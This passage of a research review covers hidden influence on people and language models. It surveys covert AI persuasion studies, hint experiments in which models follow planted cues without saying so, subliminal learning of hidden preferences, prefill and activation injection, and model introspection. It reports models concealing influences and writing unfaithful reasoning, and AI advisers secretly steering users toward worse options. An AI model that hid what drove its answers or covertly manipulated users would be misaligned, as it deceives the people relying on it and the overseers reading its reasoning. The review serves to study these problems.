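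People also leave out the AI's contribution when they remember it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Fiona Draxler and colleagues found that people did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text that an AI had written for them, yet generally did not name the AI as an author in public. Their sense of ownership increased with their influence over the text. Failing to mention an AI is therefore poor evidence that someone believes the work is their own, since they may know who wrote it and prefer not to say. The same doubt applies to the 85 per cent of analysts who never mentioned the agent.

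### Advertisements and advisers with a hidden aim

The AI in these studies had no stake in the outcome, but advertisers do. Brian Tang, Kang Shin and colleagues found in *Ads that Talk Back* that people often missed the advertisements in a chatbot's answers. Adding the advertisements made the chatbot only slightly worse at answering questions, so poor answers would not have revealed them. When the chatbot disclosed its advertising, people tended to ask it in ordinary language to change their advertising settings rather than click on the notice.

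The experiment shows that people easily miss an advertisement inside an answer, but a reader who misses one may also ignore the product. A study by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), gives better evidence that a hidden aim can change preferences. The researchers gave 233 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three worse ones. People rated the options before and after consulting an AI adviser, which was either neutral or secretly instructed to promote a worse option. Some of the secretly instructed advisers could also draw on a set of established influence tactics.

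Unlike the analysts, people whose advisers had a hidden aim shifted towards worse options, by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Most still called the advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 87 per cent said so of one kind of misaligned adviser and 79 per cent of the other, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. Some of these people may have noticed the hidden aim, since a person can find a salesman useful and still know that he is selling.

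### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers gave people a task to do with an AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a hidden lean in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. After giving users four weeks to get used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups.

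For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with a secret instruction about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. When a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, this version was supposed to add one or two sentences against the user's existing view of basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. Everyone else used the normal version. In the final survey, about 510 of the people who had used the normal version formed the third group and had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. All other respondents chatted about autumn.

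Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved people about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale towards the side the chatbot had argued (0.034 standard deviations, 95 per cent interval 0.00 to 0.07). One open conversation moved people about half a point (0.36 standard deviations). Velez and colleagues estimated that in a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, stealth persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points.

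The stealth group, whose chatbot had the secret instruction, was slightly more inclined than people who used the normal version throughout to say that the chatbot was biased and was trying to persuade them, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. So a company that tried this would gain very little and might lose some customers. Velez and colleagues point out that participants had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive material, which may have put some of them on guard.

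The result supports Tadepalli's (2026) argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the outside world. But it doesn't show that hidden influence is harmless. A shift of this size could decide a close election, and the chatbot made its case far less often than the researchers intended.

### What each study measured

The experiments did not all test for the same kind of effect, and people often discuss a finding about one kind as if it were about another. In the table, a dash means that a study's main findings do not cover the point.

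| Study | Did the AI sway people? | Did they notice? | Did they claim authorship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | Yes, strongly, on analytical choices | Unclear; few mentioned the agent when justifying their choices | Just over half rated the advice as more their own |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Yes, on public issues | Most did not | – |
| Zindulka and colleagues | – | – | They often misremembered the source a week later |
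| Draxler and colleagues | – | They knew an AI had written the text | Not in private, but they rarely credited the AI in public |
| Tang, Shin and colleagues | – | Many missed the advertisements | – |
| Sabour, Liu and colleagues | Yes, towards worse options | Unclear; most called the adviser helpful | – |
| Velez and colleagues, stealth group | Barely | Slightly | – |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | Yes, strongly | Yes, very clearly | – |

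The last two rows are the most instructive because they come from the same experiment. People rated the chatbot in the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher on intent to persuade than the one that chatted about autumn, and it still changed their minds. The stealth group noticed much less persuasive intent and hardly changed their minds. Resistance to noticed influence therefore can't explain the difference between the two groups. A study showing that an AI swayed people doesn't show that they were unaware of it, and the analyst trial is the only one here that looked at both influence and authorship in the same people.

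### Why the analysts moved and the chatbot users barely did

Part of the explanation must be that the analysts had little to give up. They had never heard of Greenfields, and each option was respectable, whereas the chatbot argued against opinions that people already held. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and the stealth effect was no larger among people with mild opinions than among those with strong ones. One open conversation was also enough to shift opinions on the subject. And the analysts who had taken a side often gave it up, though a side taken a few minutes earlier in an exercise is easier to abandon than a political opinion.

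Exposure explains more of the difference. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics news story and some suggested topics to every version of the chatbot. Even so, 40 per cent never saw basic income mentioned. The analysts, by contrast, all had to make every decision, and the agent gave an opinion on each one.

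Velez and colleagues could estimate the effect among people the chatbot actually reached. People in the stealth group were 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued the assigned side. If the instruction could affect people only through such conversations, dividing the overall effect by 0.51 gives the average effect on people who had one because of the instruction. That average is 0.068 standard deviations, about twice the overall effect but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

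More mentions did not persuade people more, either. The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations each, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. That range is narrow, and nobody in the experiment got anything like a steady stream of arguments.

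Each mention also had little content. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found across nearly 19,000 conversations that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and traced the advantage to how much information the systems could deliver quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached human experts could match it. A chatbot that may add only two sentences in passing cannot deliver much information, so it is probably much less persuasive.

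What people are doing when the influence reaches them also matters. The analysts needed an answer to the question the agent was advising them on, and couldn't finish without one. Someone asking a chatbot about her tax return has no reason to settle her view of basic income, and can ignore a remark about it. This distinction seems better than one between practical tasks and politics, because the writing assistants shifted opinions on political subjects while people were writing about those subjects.

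Velez and colleagues have some evidence for this. Before the main experiment, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, and paid people to discuss social media with it. Compared with a version told to be balanced, it moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the later stealth effect. The instruction was just as hidden, but people were discussing the subject because the researchers had asked them to. The comparison isn't perfect, because the subject was different and the instruction allowed the chatbot to argue at length, so attention and the amount of argument changed together. An experiment that gave people the same two sentences in both settings would separate the two effects.

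The timing of the surveys may exaggerate the contrast. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but a stealth remark might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the average. These people were not a random group, so the figure is only suggestive. The effect of the social media instruction also faded, from 0.17 to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues planned a later survey that could have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, but dropped it when the stealth effect proved so small.

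The analyst trial has a similar limitation, because it measured only choices made within a single task. An analyst who counted every farm equally because Claude made a good case for it may go back to her usual method on the next job. Claude would then have influenced one report but not her views.

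## How a language model's reasoning can be steered without the model saying so

In the analyst trial, somebody had steered Claude with hidden instructions about which options to favour before Claude steered the experts. Researchers control everything a model is given, so they can ask it the same question with and without an interference and read what it writes before each answer.

### Four places where influence can enter

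An outsider can act on a model's prompt, its earlier output, its activations or its training data. Each leaves different evidence behind.

| Where it enters | Example | What the model has to go on | What an observer could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction buried in a web page | The text, while it stays in the prompt | The text, given the complete prompt, which users seldom see |
| The model's earlier output | A prefill | The text, marked as the model's own | A mismatch with the developer's log of what the model really generated, if there is a log |
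| Activations | Concept injection | No text, except what the change leads the model to write | Unusual activations, if someone recorded them during the run |
| Training data | Examples that favour one brand | Altered weights, usually with no memory of the examples | The examples, if someone kept them, and differences from an earlier version of the model |

Text inserted into a model's output doesn't always influence what the model writes next. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes attempts to make a model continue reasoning that ended in a planted hint. The model tended either to stop reasoning immediately or to start a new paragraph with a word like "Wait" and ignore the hint. The researchers had more success when they rewrote the hints in the model's own style, added a statement that the reasoning was unfinished, and blocked words such as "Wait" for the next 200 tokens.

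Altering a model's activations leaves the least evidence to find. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to strongly prefer a certain animal, then copied some of its activations into a version without that training. The second model showed the preference too, although neither its prompt nor its weights had anything to do with the animal. Separate experiments test whether a model can notice altered activations or a prefill.

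### Hint experiments

Most of the evidence on whether models admit to an influence comes from planting cues in the prompt. A typical experiment goes as follows:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again, adding a cue to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer changes to C.
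4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue and relies on it. Another language model usually does the checking.

Some answers would have changed anyway, so researchers also estimate how often the model switches to C by chance.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose that letter even when it was wrong, and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

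Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, but two such models still usually failed to mention the cues that changed their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested them with six kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion, an answer key in the question's metadata, a black square beside the right option in every example, and an earlier answer scripted into the model's own turn. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the cue was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

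Young tested the same six kinds of cue on 12 models whose weights are public. The rate at which models acknowledged the cues ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, depending on the model. Among the kinds of cue, the rate was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, for those that appealed to the model's own earlier answer. These cues may look less like an outside influence, but in the version that Anthropic released, the user also tells the model not to anchor on its previous response, which gives the model a reason not to mention that response.

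None of these percentages is very precise. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to repeat Chen and colleagues' DeepSeek-R1 result and found the model much more open than they had. When an older Claude model was the judge, the figure was close to the original.

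### Results on newer models

Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. The Redwood study tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But the developers of the newest models publish only summaries of the models' reasoning, which may leave out some mentions.

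All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. The median gap was still 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right unaided. Perhaps a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives the model something to write about. If so, the most damaging influences are also somewhat easier to detect.

The amount of work a hint requires also matters. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models on questions they could normally answer correctly. Some hints gave a wrong answer outright. Others gave it as a puzzle, such as turning X and D into numbers (counting A as 0), adding them, and taking the remainder after dividing by four. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to C.

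All 11 models followed the simple hints more often than chance would explain. The models that were most open about using hints followed them without acknowledgment 3 percentage points more often than the chance rate, and GPT-5.5 did so 38 points more often. With the puzzle hints, the rate of unacknowledged following fell close to chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the puzzle hints, but it nearly always wrote out its working.

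A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next token, so it has to write out longer calculations in the text. Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether models ignored a puzzle because they couldn't solve it or because they were less willing to use the result once they had written it down. The limit on silent calculation varies between models. Most needed to write out the working when the puzzle involved multiplying large numbers, but Opus 4.8 did almost as well without it. Models usually wrote out the steps even when they could have solved a puzzle silently, so further training might remove the habit.

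Training can change how often a model conceals a hint's influence. Dhoot and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developer publishes the model's intermediate training stages. After learning from example answers, the model followed 19 per cent of simple hints and concealed that it had done so in 43 per cent of those cases. It often wrote that its own calculation gave one answer and the metadata another, and that it would go with the metadata. After a further stage, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, it followed fewer hints (15 per cent) but concealed this more often (57 per cent of those cases). It now tended to rework the problem until its reasoning led to the planted answer.

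Chatbot users often read only the final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". The words appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 per cent of cases, in the reasoning alone in 55.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. A word search is a crude measure because a model can mention a hint without relying on it, but the gap between the reasoning and the answer is too large for that to explain all of it.

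A model can admit an influence and still give it the wrong weight. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told three small models that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right. All three sources made that answer more likely, with the professor having the largest effect and the friend and the dog having about the same effect. One model acknowledged the dog's influence, writing, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

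The researchers also tested sources with a stated accuracy. If a source picks the right one of four options with probability *r*, and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, its suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested option by 3*r*/(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.25 this factor is 1, so the suggestion should make no difference, and at lower values of *r* it should count against the option. The two models in this test still moved towards the suggested answer when the source was right 25 per cent of the time or never right.

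Models also respond to cues that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma misread it only once in 30. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "hooked on being accepted". The story remained a comedy when the researchers replaced "hooked on" with "love".

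### Subliminal learning

A model can even acquire a preference from training data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual design:

1. A standing instruction tells one model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might reply with 654, 823, 571 and 298.
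3. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model but never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Student models often name their teacher's favourite animal. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats. The students named the cat 3 per cent of the time when training could change all their weights, and 87 per cent of the time when the researchers left the original weights alone and trained only a very small add-on.

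Feng and colleagues found that students trained without such add-ons, which engineers call LoRA, also pick up the preference, though they need far more data. Nief and colleagues' earlier conclusion that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA now looks wrong.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same model, which they had a theoretical reason to expect. An instruction to love owls slightly changes the probabilities of many of the teacher's outputs, including numbers. If a student with the same starting weights learns to copy those numbers, it also becomes more like the teacher in other ways. A student with different starting weights can learn the same numbers without acquiring the teacher's preference for owls.

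Later work suggests that a shared starting point matters a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what small models had in common. Among students that chose the animal with a higher probability than any student in a comparison group, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. It was 6 points when they had the same initial weights but had read their original training texts in a different order, and less than 1 when both the weights and the order differed. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skill at counting letters can also pass from a teacher to a student of the same kind, but that a student built on a different model gained almost nothing.

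An observer could sometimes find evidence in the numbers. Tang and colleagues made new lists by drawing numbers at random in the proportions the teacher had used. In one family of models, these lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, so someone who counted the numbers and compared them with normal lists might notice a difference. In another family, the figure was only 5 to 36 per cent. In a related experiment, a teacher that favoured, say, the United Kingdom answered everyday questions, and researchers removed every answer that mentioned it. The preference passed even to unrelated models, but people and models who read the remaining answers could often spot subtle signs of it.

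Testing the student can also miss the preference. Nief and colleagues trained one student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, under a standing instruction that called the student ChatGPT. With that instruction, 97.9 per cent of the student's answers to questions about its preferences mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9 per cent when the instruction called it Qwen. If someone asks the student why it likes wolves, its prompt contains nothing it could cite as the cause, and it will probably give the sort of reason people give for liking wolves.

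One explanation is that the student learns to shift its own activations in the same direction that the instruction shifted the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this, reporting that preferences researchers could not produce by altering activations directly also failed to pass to the student through the numbers. Tang and colleagues found a similar relationship, but it disappeared when they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference, so the mechanism remains unsettled.

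### What an omission shows

When a model leaves out a cue that changed its answer, the written reasoning may be false. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, which a reader would have taken for an ordinary calculation. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites other cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while using one.

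Reasoning can also be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, had models answer the same question many times. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned a hint from a professor rose to nearly 90 per cent for one model but stayed below 50 per cent for two others. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were in metadata or black squares. A user who sees only one attempt benefits little from a mention in another.

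In their other, more persuasive test, they replaced reasoning that didn't mention the hint with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so in those cases the reasoning had helped to produce the answer. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* similarly suggests that a hint often steers the reasoning as the model writes, and that the model may not mention the hint because doing so wouldn't help with the task. The resort commercials may have affected students in much the same way.

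*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites researchers who hold a third view, that the model uses the text to store intermediate results, much like scrap paper, and that it was never meant as a record. People don't expect scrap paper to list everything that influenced a calculation, so this is a fair defence of the model. But many people do treat the text as a record. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on such reasoning and estimated that 217 relied on it to explain what a model was doing or to show that it was safe.

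An experiment that only checks whether the model mentions a hint can't show which of these views is right. But whichever is right, a reader who finds no sign of outside influence in a model's reasoning can't conclude that there was none.

What models write most resembles human confabulation when they explain an answer afterwards. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Internally, the model partly relied on stored patterns for adding numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. Nisbett and Wilson's theory fits this well, because the model gave the standard account of how people add.

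The comparison works less well for reasoning that comes before the answer, because a model's written steps can still change what it concludes, whereas a person who confabulates has already made the choice. Such reasoning is closer to thinking aloud, which Ericsson and Simon considered fairly reliable in people. Another difference is that Maier's students couldn't look back at the moment when the cord moved, whereas a hint in the prompt is still there when the model writes its explanation. Forgetting therefore can't explain why the model leaves the hint out.

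Confabulation is also sincere, and it is hard to say what sincerity would mean for a model. A model that mentions the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer is more like an analyst who remembers the agent's advice and leaves it out than a shopper who has no idea that position mattered. But the omission may just be a habit from training. Researchers can ask a model the same question again without the hint, so they can often identify which answers the hint changed. Nisbett and Wilson could not do this for the students who named Tide.

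## Whether a language model can notice a thought put into it

Changing a model's activations, unlike putting a hint in its prompt, adds no text for it to read. If the model correctly reports such a change, and nothing it has read or written reveals the change, the information must have come from its own processing. Altered activations therefore test introspection better than hints do. In experiments since 2025, some models have sometimes reported the changes correctly, but researchers disagree about what those models detect.

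### Concept injection

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for every token. Concept injection adds the pattern for a concept to those numbers while the model is working. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models in this way:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
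2. Do the same for many other words and take the average.
3. Subtract the average from the activations for bread. The difference, *v*, is the pattern for bread.
4. In a new conversation, change the activations *h* at that layer to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.
5. In that conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and does so on some trials, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.

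Suppose a layer had only three activations per token. If they were (5, 1, 2) for bread and (3, 1, 4) for the average word, *v* would be (2, 0, −2). Adding *v* at a strength of 2 would change activations of (4, 6, 1) to (8, 6, −3). Real layers have far more activations, and even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has 4,096 per token in each layer. The method is imperfect because a pattern that researchers label "bread" may also carry other meanings for the model.

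A model could say that it detects bread without any introspection, so Lindsey set four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy**: the model's description of its internal state is true.
- **Grounding**: the description depends on that state, and would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a neural network because its training taught it to is accurate, but its description isn't grounded.
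- **Internality**: the state affects the description directly, and not through text the model has already produced. A model that keeps writing about bread could work out that something was wrong by reading its own words.
- **Metacognitive representation**: the model registers a fact about its state before it reports it. If an injection simply pushes a model to say "love", and the model completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word, it has not recognised anything.

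The experiment tests the first three fairly directly. Naming the injected concept correctly shows accuracy, and a comparison with trials without an injection shows grounding. For the third, Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept. He did not demonstrate the fourth, and his evidence for it is indirect. An urge to say "bread" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes" when asked whether there is an injected thought, so the model seems to need a further step.

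### What Claude reported

Lindsey injected 50 randomly chosen words and had another Claude model judge the replies. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did about as well, and other models did worse. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the standard Claude models reported an injected thought.

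At low injection strengths, the model usually noticed nothing. At high strengths, the concept took over its reply, and sometimes the text became garbled. In one case, the injected word was "ocean", and the model denied detecting any thought but added that the ocean remained calm. In another, it denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injection. That reply would not count as a success, since the model could have learned about the injection from its own text.

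Lindsey checked two less interesting explanations. An injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, but the same injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model might also claim a detection because doing so let it talk about the concept. But when the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18 per cent of 50 trials.

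The model did much worse when nobody had told it about injections. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent of trials with one, but only two of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept. The result of no false alarms in 100 trials therefore applies only to the more specific question.

### Disowning a word

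Lindsey also tested whether models could recognise words that someone else had put into their replies. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident.

He then repeated the test, injecting the pattern for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the prefilled answer. The model disowned the word less often. Sometimes it claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the prefill, did not have this effect. The model apparently compares the answer with what its earlier activations were leading up to, and accepts it if they match.

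This result resembles Wegner's "I Spy" experiment, in which people rated a stop they were forced to make as more intended if they had heard the matching word shortly before it. The model result also shows how someone with access to a model's activations could get it to accept a planted sentence as its own. This effect was strongest at a layer a little over halfway through the model, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts, so the two probably depend on different mechanisms.

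### Prefills without an injection

Most outsiders cannot access a model's activations, but many developers can write text into its turn. Safety researchers do this routinely, for example to see whether a model will keep behaving badly when its response starts that way. Their results are hard to interpret if the model can tell that it did not write the start. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues studied this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They define prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish text it produced in its own turn from text that somebody else supplied or changed there.

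The researchers had to rule out other reasons a model might reject a prefill. If someone inserts a sentence about wanting to take over the world, a model may refuse to continue because the sentence is harmful, without recognising that it came from outside. A model may also reason that a character like its own wouldn't hold such a view. They therefore used two-option questions that the model answered consistently, and inserted the opposite answer.

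When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of the prefills that opposed its preferences, with no false positives. Models often went back to their usual answer without mentioning that the inserted one was foreign. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model called the text foreign, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer. Someone who imitated a model's style well could therefore avoid being reported but still fail to change what the model did.

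In longer, more realistic tasks, such as repairing software, models sometimes disowned the inserted turns. Whether they did depended heavily on the task, on whether the inserted work had succeeded, and on small traces of formatting. An outsider who knew the model's habits could use the same cues to identify those turns, so prefill awareness, unlike the effect of injecting "bread" beforehand, needn't involve introspection.

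### Signals that do not reach the answer

Nobody outside Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude, so other researchers have used models whose weights are public. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a 64-layer version of Qwen. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, and stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The wording of that exchange was fixed in advance, so the model could not have inferred the injection from odd text of its own.

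The model's final output gave almost no sign that it had noticed an injected thought. The average probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last. Under some prompts, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100 per cent around layer 60, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

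The model's answer reflected the injection more when the prompt included a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier processing. The probability of "yes" then rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection, but only to 0.8 per cent without one. But the same document reduced a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. The injections also made Qwen up to 26 points more likely to say "yes" to questions it tended to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Part of the effect may therefore be a general push towards "yes" when the model is unsure, although the increase was larger for the question about injections, at up to 39 points.

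In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, describe a two-stage mechanism by which Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injected thought. Soon after the injection, a very large number of internal features respond, each to particular kinds of disturbance. Together they suppress a smaller set of "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise push the model to say "no". When the researchers reset the most important gates to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

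Before its developers trained it to hold conversations, Gemma said "yes" on about 40 per cent of trials whether or not a thought had been injected. OLMo became able to tell trials with an injection from trials without one when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The same kind of training made an OLMo model more likely to conceal that it had followed a hint, so it doesn't make models more open in general.

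Later training may also suppress reports, because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that produces refusals. This raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false positives from 0 to 7.3 per cent, at a lower injection strength than in the gate experiment. Training a single extra pattern to encourage accurate reports raised detection by about 75 percentage points for concepts outside the training examples, with no false positives. When a model doesn't report an injected thought, the reason may therefore be how it learned to answer such questions more than a lack of information.

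### Detection without identification

In Macar and colleagues' experiments, the mechanisms that detected an injection were mostly separate from those that named the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald reached a similar conclusion from models' mistakes in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of trials, but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 per cent. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

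The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the content, they should sometimes have guessed a related word, such as "music" when the researchers injected "violin". Lederman and Mahowald compare these guesses to the confabulation that Nisbett and Wilson described in people.

Even the correct names may not come from introspection. Injecting a pattern for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that has said "yes" may name it for that reason alone. Correct identification was far less common when the injection stopped before the model began its reply. However, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that, after the injection stopped, Qwen's activations still carried information about which of nine concepts they had injected. At one late layer, the activations correctly indicated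 "programming" almost every time it was injected and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being pushed towards its name.

They also found that injected models agreed with some strange suggestions. At one setting, Qwen said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At the layers where it did distinguish the two, it reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of the strange suggestions, so some real detection remained after these controls.

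### Finding where the injection was

In small models, a bias towards "yes" can fully explain the apparent detection of injected thoughts. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B and either asked whether it detected a thought or asked a factual question whose answer was plainly no, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections raised the tendency to say "yes" by almost exactly the same amount in both cases. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), the large Claude models did not have this problem.

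Hahami and colleagues therefore gave Llama tasks that it could not solve just by tending to answer "yes". When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model identified the sentence up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. When they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, it picked the stronger one up to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. It managed this only when the injection was in the early layers.

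Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, added the option of answering that nothing had happened. In trials with an injection, three models from different families identified which of ten positions had received it 44 to 66 per cent of the time on average. They correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials without an injection, so false alarms were much more common than in Lindsey's experiment. Zou and colleagues also traced the answer to two groups of components, one affecting whether the model reports a position and the other which position. When they combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one position with the second group's outputs from an injection at another, the answer usually matched the position of the second group's injection.

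Finding the altered sentence may be easier than it sounds. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of nine sentences had been altered, using a model's activations just before it answered. Even with an untrained version of OLMo, whose weights were random, the classifier was right 37 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Once the model had had a little training, the classifier was right 98 per cent of the time, though the model's own answers were still no better than chance. By the end of its basic training, the model chose the right sentence 89.6 per cent of the time.

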